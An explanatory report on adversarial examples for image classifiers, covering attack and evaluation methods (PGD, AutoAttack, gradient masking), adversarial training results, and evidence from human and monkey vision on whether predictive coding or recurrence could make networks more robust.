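# Predictive coding, recurrence and alternative activation functions as defences against adversarial examples

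## Adversarial examples, how robustness is measured, and the proposed remedies

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". The most accurate classifiers are artificial neural networks, which get nearly every picture right on some standard test sets. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported a weakness in these networks in 2013. Somebody who knows the network can alter a picture so slightly that no person would notice, and the network will then misclassify it, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In the best-known case, which KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* reproduces, a model labels a photograph "panda" with 60% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99% confidence after a change too small to show up in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

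People do not seem to make mistakes of this kind, or at least not as readily, which has led some researchers to propose building networks more like the brain. In predictive coding, higher layers of a network predict the activity of lower layers, and the prediction errors are used to correct the higher layers. Recurrence is more general, and means feeding a network's activity back into itself over several time steps. Other researchers propose keeping the connections between units the same and replacing the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit, with one that responds less extremely. Others argue instead that today's networks are simply too small. It is hard to judge between these positions because many published defences have withstood one attack and then failed against another.

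### From pixels to a label

A feedforward classifier passes information in one direction, from the pixels to the answer. Take a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes on which researchers test most defences. It measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through its activation function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on up the network. In symbols, layer k computes

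hₖ = φ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where Wₖ holds the weights, bₖ the constants, and φ is the activation function. The last layer produces one score per class, known as a logit. A final function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the answer.

The usual choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise. Its slope is 0 for negative input and 1 for positive input, and its output has no upper limit. The logits of a ReLU network of any depth are therefore piecewise linear in the pixels. They are exactly a linear function of the pixels plus a constant as long as the same units stay switched on, and the slopes change only when the input to some unit crosses zero.

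Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how bad the output is for a picture whose correct label is known. The loss is typically the negative logarithm of the probability on that label. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and the training procedure moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation works for the pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to the picture shows how to change the pixels to make the classifier do worse. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls differentiability a double-edged sword because it lets engineers train a network but also lets an adversary steer it.

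### The perturbation budget

Write f(x) for the class that the network assigns to picture x, and y for the correct class. An adversarial example is a picture x′ = x + δ, with all its pixel values still in the valid range, such that

f(x′) ≠ y although ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how δ is measured. The most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot and the rest only a little.

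These budgets are small compared with the typical distance between two pictures. A picture from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, usually enters a network as 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The standard ℓ∞ budget there is 4/255. Changing every number by that amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 6, whereas the typical ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet pictures is about 130, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

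The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. No program can check this, because whether a picture still looks like a cat depends on how people see it. The assumption is false if the budget is large enough, because an attacker can then turn any picture into any other.

A model's clean accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly without an attack, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but one may also exist where an attack fails, since a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and it can only fall as attacks improve.

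### Why such small changes have such large effects

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of neural networks. For example, suppose a single unit adds up 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either plus or minus 0.01. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can raise every pixel that has a positive weight and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by 8/255. Each change shifts the sum by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 shifts have the same sign, so together they raise the sum by about 0.96. If the attacker chooses the directions at random, the shifts mostly cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.017.

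If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the unperturbed sum is only about 0.3 in size, much smaller than the aligned shift and much larger than the random one. In general, the aligned shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the random shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For weights of equal size, the ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture. *An economics analogy for why adversarial examples work* (2016) compares the effect to a shop that adds a tiny markup to each widget and still makes a large profit because it sells so many.

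This explains why ordinary camera noise is harmless but a calculated perturbation is not. It also suggested the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little computation. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by the whole budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. The linear account does not explain why the trained weights pick out patterns that mean nothing to a human observer.

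Adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another, and the second network frequently makes the same wrong guess as the first. Networks would not agree like this if the patterns were independent accidents of training. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), proposed that photographs contain faint, high-frequency patterns that predict the class in both the training and test pictures. People do not notice these patterns, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, so the network uses these non-robust features along with the shapes that people go by.

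The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" perturbs photographs of, for example, birds until a standard network classifies them as bicycles, then labels them "bicycle". It does the reverse with photographs of bicycles. To a person, every label in the new training set is wrong, yet a fresh network trained only on this set does well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Since the visible shapes in the training set pointed to the wrong class, whatever the network learned about real bicycles must have come from the perturbations.

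The two accounts are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues explain why the weights line up with invisible patterns, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a tiny push along those patterns adds up to a large effect. But the accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem is that many small changes add up, a less responsive activation function might well dampen the effect. If the problem is that fragile patterns in the data help the network classify correctly, a new activation function or a feedback loop will help only as far as it stops the network from using those patterns, and ordinary training will keep pushing the network back towards them.

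Geometry may also contribute to adversarial examples. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors in ten million random tests, but its boundary between the classes was wrong along most axes, so it still assigned some points to the wrong sphere. In high dimensions, it is much easier to classify almost all points correctly than to classify every point correctly. The data contained no non-robust features that could explain the errors.

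### How attackers search

The standard white-box attack, meaning one that knows the whole model including its weights and any defence, is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

Here L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size, such as 2/255. The projection Π clips any pixel outside the budget or the valid range to the nearest permitted value. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes some tens of steps, and often restarts from several other points. Taking many steps helps because the network is only piecewise linear, so a direction that works well at the original picture may work poorly a few steps later.

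Other attacks do not need the target's gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on one model, possibly a substitute they built themselves, and applies them to another. A query-based attack needs only the target's outputs. The attacker tries a change, keeps it if the scores move in the desired direction, and repeats this, often thousands of times. Both use less information than a white-box attack, so a well-designed white-box attack should do at least as well.

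Because the result depends so heavily on the attacker's skill, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein in 2020 assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART* that when Croce and Hein ran it on more than fifty published defences, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One maximises the usual loss, and the other maximises a ratio of differences between logits. This ratio stays the same if a model multiplies all its logits by a constant, so inflated confidence cannot stall the attack. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square, is a query-based attack that changes random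 square patches without using gradients.

Some models include randomness, for instance by adding noise to the input, so a single gradient reflects one draw of the noise and may point in almost any direction. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws at each step; a hundred draws cut the noise in the estimate tenfold. The final test also needs repeating, because a model that misclassifies a perturbed picture on one draw in ten will look robust on that picture in nine single tests out of ten. Talluri describes a recent case in which image-generating diffusion models were used to "purify" pictures before classification. These defences had scored well until Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradient calculation and sampled the randomness properly. The robustness then collapsed, even for versions that took a majority vote over many runs.

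### Adversarial training and the current record

The defence that has held up best is also the most direct. In adversarial training, the engineer attacks the network at every step of its training and has it learn from the resulting adversarial examples, generated afresh as the weights change. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), wrote this down as a game with two players. The engineer picks weights θ to minimise the expected value of

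max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

and PGD approximates the inner maximum. With ten attack steps per update, training costs roughly ten times as much as usual. It also tends to require a larger network, since the boundary between classes now has to keep clear of a small box around each picture, where before it only had to keep clear of a point.

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training changes what the network responds to, beyond blocking one attack. When Madry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits with increasingly large ℓ2 budgets, it resisted the attacks until the budget reached about 4. The successful perturbations at that size removed part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4 or a 7, roughly as a person would, and no longer looked like noise.

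The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under any stronger attack found since. The top model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It is a very large convolutional network trained on 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to the usual data. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%, so an attacker can turn a right answer into a wrong one on about 2,000 of the 10,000 test pictures. The model was still in first place in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings.

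For ImageNet at 4/255, a Swin-L (a large vision transformer) by Xu ranks first on the same leaderboard, where scores near the top are just under 60%. Outside the leaderboard, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model with one billion parameters trained on a billion images. Differences of a few tenths of a point between papers mean little. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested CIFAR models on a quarter of the test images with three of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

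Making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images but a hundred classes, it was 17.5 points lower. Most of the CIFAR comparisons use a related architecture because no figure had been published for the exact one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) shows the same trade-off within a single method, where increasing one training parameter raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 models now lose much less than the average, perhaps two points compared with ordinary networks of similar design.

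### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the most common reason that defences are overestimated. It occurs when a model's gradients send the attack in the wrong direction or stall it, although adversarial examples exist nearby. This can happen even in a single unit with a sigmoid activation function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 and saturates, or flattens out, at both ends. Suppose that an output above 0.5 means "cat", and that the unit's summed input for a certain picture is 20. The exact output is about 0.999999998, but neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent that number and rounds it to 1. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which the computer then evaluates as 1 × 0. The computed gradient is therefore zero for every pixel, and PGD does not move from its starting point.

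The unit is not robust. Shifting its summed input by −25, from 20 to −5, drops the output below 0.01 and flips the answer. With 3,072 pixels and a budget of 8/255, an aligned perturbation can produce that shift if the weights average at least 0.26 in absolute value. To find the perturbation, the attacker only has to compute the gradient in 64-bit arithmetic, where the slope is 0.000000002. This is large enough for PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. The attacker can also skip the sigmoid and differentiate the summed input directly.

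Defensive distillation, a well-known early defence, trained networks so that their logits were very large at test time. This saturated the final conversion to probabilities, and the gradients vanished. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then attacked it through the logits, and the apparent robustness disappeared.

Saturation is only one way to mask gradients. A defence may also include a step such as rounding, which has no useful slope anywhere, or use randomness, which makes gradients from single draws unreliable. It may also run its input through a long chain of computations, along which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. For steps without a useful slope, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged to compute the output but replaces the step with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. An attack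 designed in this way for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

MeanSparse is an operator added at the activation functions of a network that has already been adversarially trained. It removes small deviations of each feature from its average value, on the assumption that they carry little useful information and much of the perturbation. Its developers added it to the top-ranked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, and the current RobustBench leaderboard lists the results under AutoAttack and under the strongest attack known for each model.

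| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the operator seems to add about two percentage points of robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 track and one and a half on CIFAR-10. Under PGD with BPDA, the gain disappears and both modified models score slightly lower than the originals. This stronger attack lowers the score of the unmodified CIFAR-100 leader by only 0.01 points. AutoAttack seems to measure robustness fairly accurately for conventional networks with adversarial training, but much less accurately for a network with an unusual component, and all the brain-like remedies consist of unusual components.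 Even specialists can miss the correction. As late as July 2026, Bunzel gave 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Several signs should make a reader suspicious of a reported robust accuracy. Most come from a list by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

- A transfer or query-based attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack, despite having less information.
- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
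- Random perturbations within the budget turn up errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Accuracy stays well above chance even when the budget is enormous. With a budget of 128/255 an attacker can turn every picture uniformly grey, so a correct attack must bring any classifier down to guessing.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The absence of these symptoms does not prove that a defence works, because gradients can be bad enough to weaken an attack without producing any of them. Talluri cites work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES, a respected variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain training settings.

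Many published defences have failed when other researchers attacked them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and whose inventors claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the more recent defences they examined. They chose these cases for their teaching value, so the result does not estimate the general failure rate. It is still sobering, because the inventors knew the earlier history and most had tried to attack their own defences adaptively.

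### The disagreement over design and size

A short LessWrong exchange under a post by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt illustrates the dispute about remedies well. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) argued that thought experiments can help forecast how future AI systems will behave, alongside comparisons with present systems and with humans. One commenter urged caution about the comparison with humans, arguing that adversarial examples show that deep networks process information in a qualitatively different way from the brain, and that this way is fragile in a manner hard to relate to human experience.

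A reply called this "highly debatable". It mentioned experiments on adversarial examples for human brains. It also mentioned theoretical work that attributes adversarial examples to the most obvious difference between networks and brains, which is that the networks are "much, much, much smaller".

The first commenter was not persuaded, and doubted that the brain would register a typical pixel-level perturbation as anything but noise, if at all. The commenter guessed that the right kind of recurrent connectivity would remove much of the weakness, "as in predictive coding", where hypotheses about what is in the picture help to interpret its low-level features. Failing that, a "less extremizing nonlinearity than ReLU" might do it. The commenter allowed that overparameterisation, which means having many more adjustable parameters than the training data require, might eventually get around some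 of the limits, much as a fully connected network can in principle do whatever a convolutional one does. But the commenter expected that designers would have to change networks at a fundamental level. The commenter received links in reply to the *‘adversarial examples (AI)’ directory*, a long reading list on gwern.net, to a paper proving a "law of robustness" that relates smoothness to the number of parameters, and to a study in which people guessed the machine's label for noise-like images at better than chance rates.

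Neither side offered measurements of the proposed remedies, and the guesses are too loose to specify what evidence would count for or against them. The intuition behind recurrence is that a perturbation nudging thousands of low-level features towards "gibbon" would conflict with what a panda hypothesis predicts about those features, and feedback could then suppress the nudges. But if the perturbation first shifts the higher layers towards "gibbon", their feedback will favour the gibbon. The proposal about activation functions follows from the linear account, since a unit that responds less to its summed input passes on less of the accumulated shift.

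Both remedies also resemble known causes of gradient masking. A "less extremizing" function may well be one that saturates, like the sigmoid unit stuck at 20. A recurrent network applies the same operations repeatedly, and gradients can vanish over the long chain of steps. RobustBench accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because its organisers want to exclude defences that merely make particular attacks fail. A predictive coding network that settles on its answer by repeatedly reducing its prediction errors seems to run such a loop. The standard ranking therefore provides little evidence about the designs the commenter had in mind, and evidence for them has to come from adaptive attacks in individual papers, which vary widely in quality.

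The claim about size could mean that large networks become robust through ordinary training, or that they become robust when adversarial training accompanies the extra parameters. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a guess of the second kind in a 2018 exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes. He suggested that it probably takes a larger network to classify every perturbation of a picture correctly than to classify most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough capacity and data. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed and expected that no feasible amount of computing power would remove the flaws. The leading CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models are all large and all used adversarial training, so their scores are relevant to Christiano's guess but provide almost no evidence about whether size alone would be enough.

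## Whether biological vision is robust, and whether recurrence is the reason

The case for copying the brain assumes that biological vision resists the small perturbations that fool networks, and that it does so because of feedback or recurrence rather than its size, its training or the blur of the eye. If biological vision does not resist them, the brain has no such robustness to copy. If it resists them for another reason, engineers could reproduce the brain's feedback faithfully and gain no robustness.

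### Showing people pictures made to fool networks

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels, so experiments on people use transfer attacks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues ran the best-known one in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They paired cats with dogs, spiders with snakes and broccoli with cabbage, and perturbed each photograph so that ten convolutional networks would favour the other class in its pair. An extra layer in front of the networks blurred the outer parts of the picture as the eye does, which kept the attack from relying on details viewers couldn't see. The perturbation was limited to 32/255, eight times the standard limit for ImageNet. Viewers could notice it, but with enough time they could still tell what the picture showed.

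Each of 38 people saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and then chose between the two classes. As a control, the experimenters turned some perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept their overall statistics but stopped them lining up with the picture. Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the control pictures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and participant numbers, probably the same data. It reports an error rate four to nine percentage points higher on the adversarial pictures than on the control pictures.

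In another condition, people saw an image of, say, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than degrade the images.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018), the study of noise-like images that came up in the LessWrong exchange, is less relevant than it sounds because nearly all its images contained plainly visible patterns. Its eight experiments asked people to guess which label a machine had given to a picture. The first used 48 synthetic patterns, such as a round golden blob that a network had labelled a bagel, and people picked the machine's label over a random alternative 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anybody could see the gibbon in the famous panda picture, and suggest that this may be due to the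 limits of the eye rather than the way people recognise objects.

Even the agreement on visible patterns is weaker than it first appeared. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people who could choose among all 48 labels agreed with the network on about 10% of the pictures, against 2% by chance. They then repeated the task with ten of the pictures, using alternative labels that fitted the visible features. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 28.5%, against 25% by chance.

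Veerabadran and colleagues tested people at budgets closer to those that attackers use on networks. They showed people two perturbed versions of one photograph, side by side and with no time limit. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to say which looked more like a cat. At a budget of 2/255, half the ImageNet standard, they chose the version perturbed towards the named class on 52% of trials. The effect was statistically reliable over nearly 400 participants, and it grew with the budget. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time.

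So the commenter was slightly wrong to doubt that the brain registers such perturbations as anything but noise. People still made few errors when they only had to classify a single picture, even with perturbations of 16/255.

### Why these results are only an upper bound

Accuracy under the attacks tried so far is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation, for both people and networks, but the gap may be much larger for people. An attacker can narrow the gap for a network by following its exact gradient for hundreds of steps. To attack people, the attacker has to use a model as a substitute for the brain, and a perturbation that exploits the model's weaknesses may not exploit the brain's. Trial and error is hardly feasible either, since query-based attacks often need thousands of answers about one picture.

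It is fairer to test people and networks on the same transfer attack. People do far better on it, as the figures of 52% and 85.3% show. This is evidence for the first premise, but the comparison still favours people, because the attackers computed the perturbations on networks that resemble the test network much more closely than they resemble a brain.

### Attacking neurons in a monkey

One way to narrow the gap is to build a better stand-in. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, did this for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway by which primates recognise objects. Electrodes in a monkey's IT recorded from 21 sites. For site i, with response rᵢ(x) to picture x, they defined adversarial sensitivity as

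sᵢ(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|,

using the ℓ2 norm. They averaged this over pictures and divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean pictures. The result has no units, so it can be compared with the same measure for a unit in an artificial network.

On each of the experiment's six days, the researchers computed perturbations on a network that modelled the 21 sites, showed the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures, and retrained the model on the recorded responses. The attacks improved as the model did. At ε = 1, the measured change in response grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. An ℓ2 budget of 1 is smaller than the change from turning one black pixel white. Fifty people who saw the clean and perturbed pictures in quick succession detected perturbations of this size with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

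The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the corresponding layer of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap with the adversarially trained networks may well be larger, since the researchers attacked the artificial units with exact gradients and the IT sites only through the model. With an average ℓ2 budget of about 4, smaller than the standard ImageNet budget, they could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as it normally did to one from its most preferred.

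The monkey might still have recognised the images correctly. Each perturbation targeted one site, and an animal's decision presumably draws on many neurons, which the perturbation need not push in a consistent direction. Guo and colleagues suggest that some unknown mechanism may correct the errors across the population of neurons or in a later brain area. They also consider that primate recognition may not be robust, and that nobody has yet attacked it well enough to find out. In either case, the result gives less reason to expect that copying the responses of individual neurons would improve on adversarial training.

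### Recurrence in the visual cortex

The visual cortex is certainly recurrent. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection in the pathway to IT has one or more other connections running alongside it. It is harder to establish what these connections contribute.

In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) recorded from monkey IT while the animals viewed "challenge" images, which primates recognise well but feedforward networks tend to get wrong. The top layers of convolutional networks predicted about 50% of the image-driven variance at the start of the IT response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared. For many challenge images, the object's identity could not be read out from the neurons until this later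 period. A single forward sweep is enough to produce the early response, so the delay suggests further rounds of processing.

There is also causal evidence from Kar and James DiCarlo, who temporarily inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex, which exchanges signals with IT. According to their summary, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, this impaired recognition more for the images that IT solves late.

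These findings don't establish the second premise, for two reasons. First, the challenge images are naturally difficult pictures, not adversarial ones. Recurrence might help the brain recognise a half-hidden bear but do nothing against a perturbation that an attacker has optimised. Second, recurrence may not be the only way to get the benefit. Kar and colleagues found that very deep feedforward networks and shallower recurrent ones both predicted the late responses better, and they inferred that extra layers and recurrence are to some extent functionally equivalent. This fits well with the rival view about size, because a recurrent network that runs for ten steps does much the same computation as a deeper network that reuses its weights.

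Guo and colleagues' experiment does not settle the matter for adversarial perturbations, because they counted spikes only between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared. If feedback repairs a perturbed response after 170 milliseconds, they would have missed the repair.

### What brief display can show

Of these human experiments, only the one by Elsayed and colleagues bears directly on recurrence, because it displayed the pictures so briefly. The reasoning is that a first sweep of signals travels up the visual pathway within a fraction of a second, but feedback takes longer, and by the time it returns to the early areas, high-contrast patterns have replaced the picture there. A person who sees a picture for 63 milliseconds should therefore behave more like a feedforward network. The perturbations fooled people under these conditions, but generally not when they could look for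 as long as they liked, so perhaps feedback provides the robustness that feedforward networks lack.

Elsayed and colleagues offered this as only one of two possible explanations. The other is that people with unlimited time are still highly vulnerable, but to different perturbations that attacks computed on feedforward networks do not produce. An attack computed on a good recurrent model of the brain might distinguish the two.

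Shortening the display is also an imprecise way to limit feedback. It gives the viewer less information about the picture and no chance to move the eyes, and it doesn't remove feedback altogether. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014) cites evidence that feedback can affect the next area down within 10 milliseconds, and a 63-millisecond display leaves time for several such exchanges. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018) found that shorter viewing times made information about an object's category emerge later in the brain, and interpreted this as a sign that recurrent activity was making up for the interrupted first sweep.

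A small follow-up by Veerabadran and colleagues makes the inference look even weaker. They repeated the cat-and-dog task at 32/255 with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% on adversarial pictures and 8.9% on the controls, a gap of 4.6 points, within the range they gave for brief displays. They think the perturbations may have covered up useful parts of the pictures. If so, some of the effect under brief display could have the same cause and little to do with feedback.

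### What a match with brain data establishes

Another argument for predictive coding is that networks with predictive feedback resemble the brain more closely. Guo, Choksi and colleagues tested this in *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics* (2026), using VGG16, a feedforward network that neuroscientists often use as a model of the visual cortex. They added feedback connections that predict the activity of lower layers and ran the network for up to ten iterations. They then used linear regression to predict, from the network's activity, EEG recordings of 34 people viewing 121 challenge images and 121 easier ones.

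The version with feedback predicted the recordings better than plain VGG16 in the first three of the five stages examined. In the last two, feedback helped little or made the predictions worse. Strengthening the feedback increased the benefit, and between 200 and 220 milliseconds after an image appeared, running more iterations helped more for the challenge images than for the easier ones. These results suggest that the feedback captures something about the timing of human vision.

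The results do not show that the brain uses predictive coding. The only baseline was plain VGG16, so a network with some other kind of recurrence, or just more layers, might have improved as much. The effects were moderate. The researchers did not attack either network, and a network that matches the recordings well could still be easy to fool.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, found many networks of this kind. They took 14 pretrained networks and several adversarially trained ones, and fitted each to brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures. The networks predicted activity in areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes about equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty then perturbed the pictures to change the predictions, using an ℓ2 budget of 5, which pilot tests suggested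 was too small for people to notice. The standard networks' predictions shifted drastically. In one example, the predicted response to a face picture went from strong to the opposite extreme. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect, and the adversarially trained networks were much more stable.

Good predictions of brain activity are therefore almost no guide to a network's robustness. McNeal and Ratan Murty also argue that the stable networks are better models of the brain, which seems premature because they did not scan anybody looking at the perturbed pictures. They reasoned that a model of the brain should not change its prediction when people cannot see the change in the picture, but in the monkey experiment, neurons did respond to perturbations that people could not detect.

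### Whether brain-like networks are more robust

VOneNet is the best-known attempt to gain robustness by copying anatomy. Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced it in 2020 by putting a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, in front of an ordinary convolutional network. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the front end as a bank of Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation. The filters' settings come from measurements of real neurons and stay fixed during training. The filter outputs pass through nonlinear functions modelled on two types of V1 cell, and the front end then adds random noise that imitates the variability of neural firing. It contains no feedback, so recurrence cannot explain any robustness VOneNet has.

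Dapello and colleagues reported better accuracy under white-box attacks with no loss of clean accuracy. Part of the improvement seems to come from the filters. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the filters that respond to fine stripes makes the network less robust to white-box attacks, although it helps with blurred pictures. This is slightly odd if one thinks of adversarial perturbations as fine patterns that a front end should filter out.

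The noise is the more troublesome component. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) calls it surprisingly effective and offers an explanation. With noise, a picture produces a cloud of possible responses inside the network instead of a single point. A small perturbation moves the cloud, but the new cloud overlaps the old one, so later layers that have learned to classify the whole old cloud will often still give the right answer. Clouds of different classes can overlap too, which lowers clean accuracy.

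But noise is also a known cause of gradient masking. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Hoak, Li and McDaniel planned to test seven VOneNets but had to exclude them all, because altered or masked gradients prevented them from running AutoAttack. They suggest that the earlier results may have been too favourable, but they did not measure how much of the benefit is real. That would require an adaptive attack that averages over the noise.

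In their main study, Hoak and colleagues compared the robust accuracy of 144 other networks under AutoAttack with the networks' scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests. The neural benchmarks measure how well a network predicts recordings from the visual cortex, and the behavioural benchmarks measure how closely its answers and errors resemble those of people. The engineering benchmarks measure things like accuracy on distorted pictures. The table shows what share of the variation in robust accuracy is explained by the average score in each group of benchmarks.

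| Benchmarks | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Resemblance to the brain explains very little here. At the two smaller budgets, the engineering scores, which do not compare networks with brains, explain about twice as much as the neural scores. The decline at larger budgets is probably partly because ordinary networks all fail there, which leaves little variation to explain. Even the largest budget is only a quarter of the ImageNet standard.

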